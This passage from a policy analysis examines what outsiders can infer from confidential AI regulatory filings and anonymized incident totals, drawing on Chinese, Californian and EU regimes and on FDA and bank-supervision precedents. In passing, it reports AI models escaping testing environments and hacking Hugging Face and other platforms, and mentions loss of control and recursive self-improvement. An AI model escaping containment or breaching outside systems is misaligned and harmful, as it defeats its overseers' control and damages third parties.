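An observer could learn more from a long wait. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). If 10% of applicants had serious trouble with the tests, and 70% of those waited more than six months, compared with 10% of the others, a wait that long would raise the chance that an applicant had serious trouble from 10% to 44%. But the CAC publishes the date when a filing succeeds, not the date when the company applied, so an observer would have to get the application date from the company.

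### The lists and enforcement campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The generative AI list has grown quickly. Bit Wise gives the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) figure for August 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* has the total for the end of that year. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) covers 2025. The newest figures come from the CAC's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The last column counts apps that need only a local registration because they call a model someone has already filed.

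| Date | Generative AI services filed | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | not given |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. In September and October 2026 the pace was 66 a month.

At least one foreign law firm has treated new filings as a sign of tougher policing. Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, a newsletter on the last two months of 2025, said enforcement had intensified significantly and gave as an example the 73 services the CAC had added to the list. The additions could equally mean that more companies were launching products, or that officials had made filing easier. There is some evidence that filing became easier, since the head of the CAC promised in August 2024 to streamline the process and lower companies'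 costs, and Beijing now gives applicants one-on-one guidance.

Local officials also have a reason to want many filings. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) touted the city's share of about 30% of the country's filed models. A regulator that treats filings as an economic achievement is unlikely to use them mainly to keep products off the market.

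Individual entries are more useful than the totals. On 9 November, a headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reported that Apple's generative AI service had completed a filing that added tablets and laptops. A foreign government could learn from this who had clearance, roughly since when, and for which devices. It would probably most like to know what Apple had changed to get clearance, such as which questions the service now declines to answer in China, but it could not learn that from the headline.

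The CAC also announces the results of enforcement campaigns. In July 2026, it said the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. The first phase of a similar campaign in 2025 dealt with about 3,500 products.

These figures reveal little about the products on the lists. Even by the end of October 2026, the two lists together had only 2,200 entries. If the CAC counts products in a similar way in its figures and its lists, at least 11,800 of the products it dealt with, or more than four in five, had no entry. It could have found those by looking at app stores, without opening any confidential filings. The fourfold rise since 2025 may also have occurred only because officials searched harder or there were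 more products to find.

### Whether a new rule points to a problem in the filings

Analysts often suppose that a regulator changes a rule because it has seen something go wrong. A new clause about stolen model weights, for example, would then suggest that a developer had reported a theft. This is plausible, since regulators collect filings partly to write better rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy.

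But officials also read newspapers and research papers, listen to lobbyists and copy foreign laws. Before attributing a new rule to the filings, an observer should check whether the filings existed when officials drafted the rule, whether they would have covered the problem it addresses, and whether that problem was already public.

China's own rules mostly fail these checks. In a Carnegie paper on how China makes AI policy, Sheehan describes how rules on recommendation algorithms led quickly to rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated media such as deepfakes), and how the two sets of rules created and then amended the registry. The first filings could not have prompted the draft rules on deep synthesis, because the CAC published that draft in January 2022 and the registry opened only in March.

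Chinese standards bodies issued the first version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a voluntary document, in September 2024. The second version, a year later, added a principle on preventing loss of control. The new principle is hardly evidence that Chinese developers had told the regulator about models escaping control. The standard filing is unlikely to contain such reports. The technical requirements for its security assessment, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, list 31 risks, and nearly all concern a model's output, including subversive content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. Loss of control was also a common topic in published research by 2025, which could explain the addition. A developer may still have told officials about an incident in private.

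The rules on companion chatbots are harder to judge. Bird & Bird reported at the end of 2025 that the CAC planned measures on AI services that imitate human personalities. The CAC and four other departments issued them in April 2026, and they took effect in July. One clause bars providers from giving records of users' conversations to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026).

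Companion apps were already popular in China, so the CAC could have learned from its files or the test accounts that companies were passing such records on. But it also had public reasons to act. South Korea's findings about DeepSeek concerned the same kind of data sharing, and California adopted a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. These reasons could explain the clause, so it should raise an observer's suspicion of Chinese companion apps only slightly.

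### California's order and the November recommendations

On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to propose stronger AI safety laws. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives its reasons at length. It cites "revelations" that people had apparently tried to create bioweapons with AI products and that AI agents had hacked companies, sometimes undetected for months. It also cites calls for regulation from the public and company leaders. It does not mention any report that a developer had filed with Cal OES.

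*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) also described the order as a response to public alarm. Earlier that month, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development.

The order asked for advice on four changes:

- placing independent auditors inside the large developers' labs
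- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more cases of loss of control

Two of these ideas are older than the filings, which developers began making under SB 53 in January 2026. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to undergo yearly outside audits (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813, the related law on independent verifiers, had been before the Legislature since early 2025 when Newsom signed it in September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, nonetheless pointed to that week's news in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. News can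 determine when a proposal succeeds even if it did not prompt the proposal.

The proposed new definition is more informative. The order calls for it to cover "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers." Kuang took this to mean the hackings in the news rather than incidents that developers had reported to the state. That reading fits better, because there would be little reason to widen a reporting duty that already covered the incidents. The request therefore suggests that the state's files lacked reports of those hackings, which is consistent with what Cal OES told legislators in August about the Hugging Face attack. When a regulator lowers its reporting threshold, observers should usually infer that the existing filings were missing something.

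The recommendations, which came out on 18 November, went beyond the order's four items. They proposed that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Of the California proposals, this last one is the most likely to be based on confidential filings. A company that used its models to design their successors would be using those models internally, so the risks should appear in the internal-use summaries it sends Cal OES. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted Cal OES on the recommendations. If several summaries had described rapid progress toward self-improvement, we would expect a proposal much like this one.

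We would also expect it if the summaries had been dull or had never arrived. Eight days earlier, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues had urged California to respond to recursive self-improvement, and their co-writer Michael Chen has since joined Cal OES. The Government Operations Agency also had four outside advisers with their own views on AI governance. An idea can easily reach a state agency through a conference or a new colleague.

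The September order referred to "multiple instances," but in November the Governor of California wrote of "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The governor may see confidential incident reports, so "dozens" could include incidents the public had not heard about. It could also be a press officer's loose phrasing, or a count that treats one runaway test reaching twenty websites as twenty incidents. Observers can partly check this by counting public cases as generously as they can. If the total still falls well short of two dozen, a confidential source becomes more likely.

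Politics may explain much of the rest. Newsom presented the recommendations in Washington, D.C., and used them to attack President Trump's record on AI, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick action on legislation in January. A bill that month would reflect the start of a new governor's term, regardless of what filings Cal OES had received over the winter.

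### The Scientific Panel's special meeting

The 60 experts on the EU's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026. The European Commission's one-sentence description of the agenda lists incidents in which people lost control of models, and technical developments in recursive self-improvement and in "monitorability," or how well people can follow what a model is doing. The Commission doesn't say what the experts concluded or whether they saw any company's filings.

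A special meeting is better evidence of concern than a regular one, which would have taken place anyway. But by October the incidents had been in the news for three months, and it would have been odd for the panel not to discuss them. A formal alert would be much stronger evidence than a meeting, because the panel's experts would have to commit to a judgment about a danger.

The item on monitorability looks like the most revealing part of the agenda, since it was less prominent in the news than the escapes. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic covered the same subject, so the agenda was a fairly good guide to what officials wanted to know. But researchers had been discussing the problem openly for over a year, so the agenda revealed little about what officials had read in confidence. Two panel members, Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, had helped write a well-known 2025 paper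 on it.

Panel members' public statements probably tell observers little about confidential filings. Each member has signed a declaration of confidentiality, so a careful member would avoid discussing a filing. Members also had opinions before they joined. For example, panel member Maarten Herbosch has argued that developers must report incidents like the Hugging Face attack. His argument rests on the text of the AI Act, so it isn't evidence of what the AI Office has in its files.

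### How Chinese publications reported Western regulators

Some of what officials in China can read about Western AI policy is public. One example is *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, a national research center for industrial control system security. A headline in late July reported OpenAI's public admission that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, but it drew no conclusion about what the company had told regulators.

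Two weeks later, the *网信产业动态周报* ran headlines on the start of the EU's new AI transparency rules, a finished American framework for voluntary evaluations of advanced models, and a White House statement that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, did not need to undergo American safety tests. The business news outlet 界面 was similarly factual in relaying Bloomberg's December report on the EU's plans.

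These items are news summaries, and any assessments that Chinese agencies write for their own leaders would be confidential. The exemption that the White House announced covered a whole category of models, and Chinese developers did not have to submit anything to benefit from it. Washington could therefore have announced it without knowing anything confidential about any Chinese model. Of these items, the White House statement is the one readers in China could most easily have misread, because it might sound like an official view that Chinese models are safe or too weak to matter.

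## What anonymized yearly totals give away

From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires Cal OES to produce an anonymized yearly report, which will give foreign analysts numbers drawn directly from confidential filings. Because the law sets the timetable, the report will come out even if officials are unwilling to talk and no incident is in the news. But so few companies file that removing their names may not hide much.

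### What California must report

The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, calls for "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since its previous report. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or US national security, along with anything another law bars it from releasing. The section does not require Cal OES to say that it has left something out.

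The word "reviewed" makes the total harder to interpret. Cal OES must review incident reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. Depending on how the agency counts, a total of three could mean three incidents at three companies, or one incident reported by a company and two members of the public. A report that arrives in late December may also be counted in the following year's total. An earlier version of the bill would have had the Attorney General summarize all incident and whistleblower reports, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly.

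The section does not require Cal OES to count or describe the internal-use summaries that large developers send it. A company could therefore warn the state every three months that a model was becoming dangerous, and the yearly total would not change.

A companion section, also on Counsel Stack, requires California's Attorney General to produce a parallel report on warnings from "covered employees," those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law protects employees who disclose that their company failed to report an incident. If Cal OES reported zero incidents and the Attorney General reported one warning, an employee might have seen something that the company kept from the state. The warning could also have been about something else, such as a misleading public statement.

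The first report had not appeared by August 2026, when the state's tracking page, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed it as due on 1 January 2027. The law is less definite, since it requires the Department of Technology to finish a separate review "on or before" that date but requires Cal OES to produce its reports "beginning" then. A report that is a few weeks late would therefore be only weak evidence of trouble. The report must go to the Legislature and the Governor, and Cal OES will probably also post it publicly under *Reports to the Legislature*.

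New York's new office must issue an anonymized yearly report, without sensitive information, starting on 1 January 2028, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The first yearly report from Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general is due a year later, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026). The EU's AI Act does not require a public yearly count of the incident reports that developers of the most capable models send the AI Office.

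| Who reports | First report | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | From 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents it has reviewed |
| California Attorney General | From 1 January 2027 | Warnings from covered employees that the office has reviewed |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2028 | AI safety, in anonymized form |
| Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | 1 January 2029 | Critical safety incidents and developments in frontier model safety |
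| EU AI Office | No yearly count required | None |

### How many companies are in the pool

California does not publish a list of the developers that SB 53 covers. LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI also passed the revenue test for large developers. The number of frontier developers has probably grown since then, because companies have kept training larger models. Companies often keep their computing totals secret, so outsiders must estimate how many have passed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and half a dozen is a reasonable guess for the end of 2026.

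The list of companies the law covers may become easier to work out. The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and one factor it must consider is whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a given company. Clearer definitions would help the public hold developers to account, but they would also let analysts identify exactly which companies a yearly total could refer to.

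### From a total to a company

Re-identification means working out which company or event an anonymized figure refers to. If SB 53 covered six developers and Cal OES reported a yearly total of one incident, each developer would have a 1 in 6 chance of being the one that filed, assuming nothing else distinguished them.

A public list of AI incidents has one event that might have met the legal definition, at a company we can call Birch. We assume there was a 70% chance that the state would include this event in its total, and that each of the six companies had a 5% chance of having one other incident that the public never heard about. A total of one then means either that the state counted the Birch event and there were no hidden incidents, or that it did not count the Birch event and there was exactly one hidden incident. The first explanation is about seven times as likely, so there is an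 88% chance that the counted incident is the Birch event.

| What Cal OES reports | Chance beforehand that the public event would count | What an observer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| One incident | 70% | 88% chance that it is the public event |
| One incident | 10% | 26% chance that it is the public event |
| Two incidents | 70% | At least one incident never became public |
| No incidents | 70% | The public event did not count |

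As the second row shows, if the public event probably fell below the reporting threshold, the total more likely refers to an incident that was not made public. Matching the only incident in the report with the only one in the news would then usually be wrong.

An observer who correctly matches a counted incident to a public event learns only that the event reached the state's files and that officials counted it. A total larger than the public list is more useful to a foreign government, because it is evidence of an incident that nobody has announced. In the example, a total of two raises the chance that there was a hidden incident from 26% to certainty, provided that Cal OES has not counted one event twice.

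Companies can learn more from the total than outsiders can, because each can subtract its own filings. If Birch filed one report and the total is two, Birch knows that one of its five rivals filed the other, and if the total is one, Birch knows that none of them filed. A foreign government can get the same advantage if a covered developer has its headquarters or a large office in its country and shares its count. SB 53 does not stop developers from announcing that they filed nothing. If five of the six did so, anyone could tell that the sixth filed every report in the total.

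Comparing figures from different dates or places can also reveal incidents. If an official told a legislative hearing in October that the state had reviewed one incident, and the January report gave a total of two, the second review must have happened in between. Once New York starts reporting, analysts can compare its total with California's. Many of the same companies will file in both states, so a difference may point to an event that only one state's rules cover.

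The more detail Cal OES adds to a total from the developers' reports, the easier it is to match that total to publicly known events. A line such as "one incident, in the third quarter, involving internal use" would rule out most events on a public list, even though it names nobody.

Public lists of incidents are also flawed. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to write its summaries and labels, has at least two overlapping entries for the July 2026 attack. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* describes a breach of one company, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* adds four other platforms. An analyst could count one incident, two or five. The first entry classifies the attack as a disruption of critical infrastructure, but Cal OES told legislators that the attack did not meet California's threshold.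 If January's total is one, the incident counted may well not be the best-known AI incident of the year.

### What a zero can mean

Cal OES's first report may well show no incidents. A zero could have at least five causes, and some should worry a foreign government much more than others.

| Reason for a zero | How it could come about | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No incidents | Nothing went seriously wrong | Very little, since a quiet year and a secretive one look alike |
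| None above the threshold | Models escaped from tests, but nobody was hurt | Many public incidents in the same year |
| None reported | A developer missed an incident, read the definition narrowly or followed a federal rule instead | A warning in the Attorney General's total, or a later lawsuit |
| None reviewed yet | A report arrived shortly before the deadline | A higher total the next year |
| None left after redaction | Officials decided that even an anonymous mention would be harmful | A note that the agency had withheld information |

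If the 2026 total reported in January is zero, the reporting threshold is a likely explanation. Most escapes from testing hurt nobody, so a zero would not contradict the "dozens of recent incidents" that the Governor of California cited in November. It would mainly show how little the current definition covers. The governor's advisers have recommended expanding incident reporting. If legislators agree, later totals could jump even if the models behave no worse.

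A zero is still some evidence that no incident occurred. Assume a 20% chance that one incident above the threshold occurred during the year. If developers report 70% of such incidents, and 80% of those reports get through review and redaction in time, then 56% of incidents reach the total. A zero would then lower the chance that one occurred from 20% to about 10%. That is mildly reassuring, but not enough for a government to relax its own monitoring.

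California's first yearly inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems" listed none, which turned out to be wrong. A 2023 law requires the inventory, which covers software that helps state agencies make decisions with serious effects on people's lives, such as those about jobs, health care or criminal justice. The state asked 204 agencies, and none of the 198 that replied reported a high-risk system, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

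The next inventory listed six high-risk AI systems in use. Three help the prison system make decisions about prisoners and people on parole, two help the California State University system detect cheating, and one looks for fraud in unemployment claims. The state had failed to report some of them the year before, according to the headline of Johnson (2026), *California admits using high-risk AI*. The legal definition of a high-risk system was the same in both years.

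The count changed partly because agencies read that definition differently. Ten agencies reported systems for the second inventory, but six later decided that theirs did not qualify, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026). The department interviewed the agencies that had reported systems, which helped remove mistaken entries, but it could not learn this way about systems that agencies never mentioned. Cal OES has the same problem. It can ask OpenAI about a report the company has filed, but it may not know to ask about an incident the company decided was below the threshold.

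### Hiding small counts

The simplest defense against re-identification is suppression, or not publishing counts below a certain size. The US agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, withholds patient counts from 1 to 10 for this reason. With six developers and a high threshold, California's total would probably be below 11 every year, so the same rule would leave the report almost empty.

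Suppression can also give away what it is supposed to hide. If Cal OES printed zeros but withheld counts from 1 to 10, a blank would prove that at least one incident had occurred, so the agency would have to withhold zeros too. Subtotals can also reveal withheld counts. If the agency reported 12 incidents in total and 11 involving stolen model weights, readers could work out that there was one incident of another kind, even if that line were blank.

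Publishing a range instead of an exact number has similar effects. American technology companies must do this when they disclose how many national security demands for user data they have received. Under a 2015 law, the USA FREEDOM Act, they can choose among several formats, and those with narrower ranges give less detail in other respects. In one format, a company reports in bands of 1,000, starting with 0 to 999, and can list different kinds of demand separately. Another allows bands of 100, starting with 0 to 99, but the company has to combine all the demands from a whole year and wait another year before publishing.

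Twitter sued the government in 2014 for the right to publish exact figures, after the FBI told it that those in its draft transparency report for the second half of 2013 were classified. In *Twitter v. Garland*, decided in March 2023, a federal appeals court ruled for the government. After reading classified evidence, the judges accepted that exact figures could show foreign adversaries which platforms the United States was watching and which were safer to use. They held that the restriction was narrow enough to satisfy the First Amendment. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

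In Twitter's case, readers knew the company but the government hid the number, whereas Cal OES will publish the number without naming the company. With only six possible companies, though, the two situations are fairly similar. Cal OES could also cite the Twitter ruling to justify being vague, because SB 53 forbids it to include information that would compromise national security, and the appeals court accepted that a number alone can do so.

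Because the lowest band starts at zero, a company that received no demands looks the same as one that received dozens. Cal OES could protect Birch well with a lowest band of 0 to 4, because one incident more or less would rarely move the total into another band. But the state would then probably print "0 to 4" almost every year, whatever had happened. The likelihood ratio of that result would be close to 1, so legislators would learn as little from it as foreign analysts would.

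### Combining figures and waiting

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has had to protect the identity of borrowers in the figures it publishes weekly. Banks that need cash can borrow from its discount window, but they worry that investors and depositors will think they are in trouble if others find out. The Federal Reserve's weekly balance sheet used to show how much each of its twelve regional banks had lent. If lending jumped in a region with only one large bank known to be struggling, traders could guess who had borrowed.

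In 2020, the Federal Reserve began combining each regional Reserve Bank's loans with its much larger securities holdings in a single line, which makes borrowers harder to identify. It still publishes the national total of discount-window loans each week, and a careful reader can still infer some of what the change hid. The Reserve Banks' securities holdings tend to rise and fall together, so if the combined figure jumps only in San Francisco, a bank in that region has probably borrowed.

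Fear of exposure can change how banks behave. *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2015) found that banks were willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points more in interest to avoid borrowing from the Federal Reserve's discount window. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the figure rose to 1.26 points. The study did not separate the effect of the Federal Reserve's weekly figures from other reasons for avoiding the window, such as fear of leaks. AI developers are legally required to report certain incidents, but many incidents are open to interpretation, and a company that expects to be identified has a reason to decide that an incident falls below the reporting threshold. Weak anonymity could therefore lower the reported totals.

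Another defense is to delay publication. Since 2010, a US law has required the Federal Reserve to name individual discount-window borrowers, but only about two years after each loan, when the news is unlikely to start a run on the bank. A delay would also give an AI developer time to fix a security flaw before readers learned of it. It would not make the total harder to match to known incidents, however, because more incidents become public over time. And the models involved would probably be out of use by the time foreign governments learned of a danger.

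Cal OES could also pool several years into one figure. Three incidents over three years are harder to match with particular events than one incident in a single year, but a sudden increase would be harder to notice. The periods would have to be separate, because overlapping totals reveal differences between years. If the total for 2027 to 2029 were three and the total for 2028 to 2030 were five, anyone could work out that 2030 had two more incidents than 2027. SB 53 also requires a report every year, so the agency would still have to publish something in the years between pooled figures.

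Pooling yearly totals across states would add few companies, because New York, Illinois and California mostly regulate the same developers. It could also inflate the total, since an incident that a company reported to all three states might be counted three times. Officials could avoid this by comparing their files, but only if each state's confidentiality rules allowed it.

This kind of multiple counting has happened in Europe. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes yearly totals of serious telecom incidents without naming the companies. Operators report to their national authorities, which send summaries to ENISA. The agency counted 170 incidents in 2020 and 168 in 2021, but the user hours lost rose from 841 million to about 5.1 billion. ENISA attributed the increase to one large incident across the EU that three countries had reported separately.

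Readers can make a good guess at the company even though ENISA did not name it. The obvious candidate is the outage of 4 October 2021, when WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram were down for about six hours. The increase of 4.3 billion hours fits this fairly well. Divided among three reports and six hours, it comes to about 240 million people per report, which is plausible if each country counted users across the whole EU. One event stood out among the 168 because it was so much larger than the others.

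For California, a sum can therefore reveal more than a count. If Cal OES published the total damage from all incidents, a single disaster could account for nearly all of it, and anyone who followed the news could name the company. A count hides the size of each incident, so it can also make a terrible year look ordinary. For example, ENISA's 2021 count was slightly lower than its 2020 count.

### Adding random noise

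Cal OES could instead add a random number, called noise, to the true total before publishing it. With a method called differential privacy, statisticians can choose enough noise to provably limit what any reader could learn. The limit depends on a number called epsilon, and a smaller epsilon means more noise and more privacy.

A common choice is Laplace noise, whose values become less likely the further they are from zero. For a count that one incident can change by at most 1, the standard deviation of the noise, a measure of its typical size, is √2 divided by epsilon, or about 2.8 when epsilon is 0.5.

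Noise of that size would obscure a total of one, two or three. If the true total were one, the published figure would be four or more about 11% of the time and below zero about 30% of the time. Officials could print negative results as zero, but that would give readers another reason to distrust a zero.

With this protection, adding one incident to the true total can make any published figure at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely. An observer who thought there was a 10% chance that Birch had filed one report could therefore raise that estimate to no more than about 15%, even if the observer already knew what all the other companies had filed. With a plain total, the same observer could subtract the other companies' reports and learn exactly how many Birch had filed.

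That guarantee covers a single incident. If Birch had filed three reports, the ratio could be as high as 4.5, so protecting all three equally well would take three times as much noise. The protection also weakens with each new figure published. If California and New York each added their own noise to a count of the same incidents, an observer could combine the two results, and the maximum ratio for one incident would rise from 1.65 to 2.7.

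Noise distorts larger totals proportionally less. A standard deviation of 2.8 is less than 2% of ENISA's 168 telecom incidents, too little to matter for tracking outages. The same noise would give a state with a handful of AI incidents the same privacy, but it would make the state's report nearly useless for telling a good year from a bad one.

Legislators might also object to receiving a number that officials had deliberately made inaccurate. Alabama sued when the US Census Bureau decided to add noise to detailed figures from the 2020 census, even though the bureau kept each state's total population exact. California's report would contain little besides the total, so the noise would have to go into the total itself. Cal OES would need to commit to a method before it knew the count, because otherwise officials who disliked the first random number could draw another.

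## Studies in which the confidential record later came to light

Outsiders can't yet check most of their inferences about AI filings, because the filings remain sealed. They can check similar inferences in some older cases from drug regulation, bank supervision and the Soviet nuclear program, where a confidential record later came to light or researchers got permission to study it.

### What drug companies told the public about rejections

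When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. Until 2025, the agency generally kept these letters secret unless it later approved the drug. Investors, doctors and foreign regulators had to rely on what the company chose to announce.

Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at the FDA, and his colleagues used the agency's own files to check those announcements. Their 2015 paper, *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, covers 61 letters that the agency sent between August 2008 and June 2013. According to RAPS's *FDA researchers make case for more transparency*, they split each letter into statements that each described one problem, then looked for the same problems in the company's press release.

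Companies announced 50 of the 61 FDA rejections, but their press releases gave few of the reasons. The releases matched only 93 of the 687 statements in the FDA's letters (14%), and 13 releases matched none. Companies were a little more open about the most expensive demands, mentioning the request for a new clinical trial in 19 of the 32 cases where the FDA made one. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients who took the drug, but only one of those companies told the public.

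A press release that didn't mention deaths therefore gave almost no reassurance. Before reading any releases, an observer who knew the overall figures would have put the chance of higher mortality at 7 in 61, or 11%. Excluding the one company that admitted it, the chance was still 6 in 60, or 10%.

The rejection itself was more informative, if the reader knew the FDA's usual reasons for rejecting drugs. Lurie and colleagues found safety or efficacy problems in 87% of the letters, a figure that CSPI's *FDA releases denial letters for unapproved drugs, a step toward transparency* cited a decade later. An analyst who assumed that any rejected drug had such a problem would usually have been right. But calculating the 87% figure required reading the confidential letters.

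Companies were far more secretive about a setback that comes earlier in the application process. Within 60 days of receiving an application, the FDA checks whether it is complete enough to review, and if not, sends a "refuse-to-file" letter. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) covers 103 of these letters, which concerned 98 of the 2,475 eligible applications that companies submitted from 2008 to 2017. The companies disclosed 16% of the letters and 5% of the 644 reasons for refusal in them. The researchers counted even vague or partial mentions as disclosure.

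Timing may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Investors often know roughly when the FDA will decide on a drug, so a company that says nothing after that date invites questions. Fewer people are waiting to hear whether the agency has accepted the paperwork.

Disclosure also varied with ownership. Companies with shares traded in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 refuse-to-file letters, or 33%, while private companies disclosed 1 of 35, and that company was preparing to sell shares to the public. If both groups faced the overall refusal rate of 4%, and no company announced when the FDA accepted its application, silence from a listed company would lower the chance of a refusal from 4% to 2.7%, and silence from a private company only to 3.9%. Some companies do announce acceptances, so a refusal is more likely after silence than this calculation suggests.

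The FDA eventually published 29 of the letters itself, typically almost three years after sending them, and only for drugs it had gone on to approve. Anyone who studied the published letters would therefore have seen mostly problems that companies had fixed. In July 2019, 66 of the 103 letters were still secret.

### What the FDA's release of letters added

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters in the name of "radical transparency." Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*, pointed out that all the letters concerned products the agency had since approved, and that the agency had already posted the vast majority of them on its website.

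A second release that September was more useful, because its 89 letters concerned pending or withdrawn applications. The FDA also promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. It would name the companies but black out trade secrets and other confidential information.

The case of Corcept Therapeutics soon tested how much such letters add. At the end of December 2025, the FDA rejected relacorilant, the company's treatment for a hormonal disorder. Corcept announced that the agency wanted more evidence of effectiveness and said the company was "surprised and disappointed." Its shares fell more than 50%, according to The Pharma Letter's *Corcept setback as relacorilant filing for hypercortisolism is rejected* (2026).

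The FDA published the letter a month later. In it, the agency wrote that it had raised concerns about the trials "on several occasions" before Corcept applied, and had told the company to "expect significant review issues." Fierce Biotech's *Corcept submitted lead asset for approval despite FDA flagging risk* presented this as contradicting the company's claim that it was shocked. BioSpace's *FDA Warned Corcept of 'Significant Review Issues' for Rejected Drug* reported that the shares fell about another 10% on the day the letter came out.

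Corcept had already disclosed the main reason for the rejection in December, so we can't conclude that the rejection was worth five times as much to investors as the reasons. The letter mostly changed what outsiders knew about the company's dealings with the FDA. Outsiders who relied on the announcement would have understood why the FDA rejected the application but been wrong about whether the company anticipated it.

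Releasing a confidential record does not always tell the public more. PharmaVoice compared FDA letters from July 2026 with what the companies had announced. Ascelia Pharma had first said only that the FDA wanted more clinical data and product documentation for its MRI contrast drug. The letter showed that officials suspected bias in how a second group of radiologists had read the study's images, which the company disputes. Galderma, by contrast, had disclosed more about the rejection of its Botox competitor than the letter revealed, because the FDA had blacked out most of the details.

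The July 2026 batch also shows that an old base rate can mislead. Only 3 of its 14 letters raised clinical issues, and most of the others were about manufacturing quality or facilities. An analyst who relied on the 87% figure and assumed a safety or efficacy problem in each case would usually have been wrong. The two groups of letters may have covered different kinds of products, but an outsider who knew only that the FDA had rejected a drug might not have been able to tell which group its letter resembled.

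Companies appear to have changed what they say now that the FDA can contradict them. In BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, an analyst said the letters bring accountability to a sector "that is far from mature." If companies have changed, the 14% match that Lurie and colleagues found is probably too low for today's announcements. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) reports that Gabriela Lenarczyk, a legal scholar who has studied the releases, still calls company statements "selective" when the FDA does not publish the letter.

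### What markets knew about secret bank ratings

US bank examiners give each bank a CAMEL rating from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), based on its capital, assets, management, earnings and liquidity. They disclose the rating only to a few of the bank's top officials, who are not allowed to share it. But researchers at the regulators have compared the ratings with share and bond prices, which show what outsiders believed at the time.

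Shareholders seem to have been bad at noticing trouble before examiners did. In 1991, Simons and Cross studied 22 banking companies whose main bank had fallen to a rating of 4 or 5 between 1981 and 1987. Only 12 of them had shareholder returns consistently below forecast in the year before the examination. A comparison group of 15 healthy banks also split about evenly.

Even for those 12 banks, Simons and Cross found little news that could have warned investors. Two of them did not appear in the index of *The Wall Street Journal*. Managers may not have known either, since insiders were mainly buying shares at six of the banks and mainly selling at only three.

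The study's main statistical test was weak. Based on its figures, the average return would have had to fall about 56 percentage points short of the forecast to count as significant, so the test could easily have missed a real but moderate loss of confidence. The near-even split between falling and rising shares is better evidence, but 22 banks are too few for it to be conclusive.

Berger and Davies (1994), in *The Information Content of Bank Examinations*, compared movements in banks' share prices around examinations with changes in the banks' confidential ratings. Prices tended to fall after a downgrade, which suggests that examiners had found bad news investors did not yet have, and that some of it then reached them. Prices did not rise similarly after an upgrade, probably because banks had already announced their good news.

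Berger and Davies also found signs of how the bad news reached investors. Examiners can require a bank to record loans as bad, and the losses then appear in its quarterly accounts. Investors could learn part of what was in the confidential file without a leak or a statement from the regulator.

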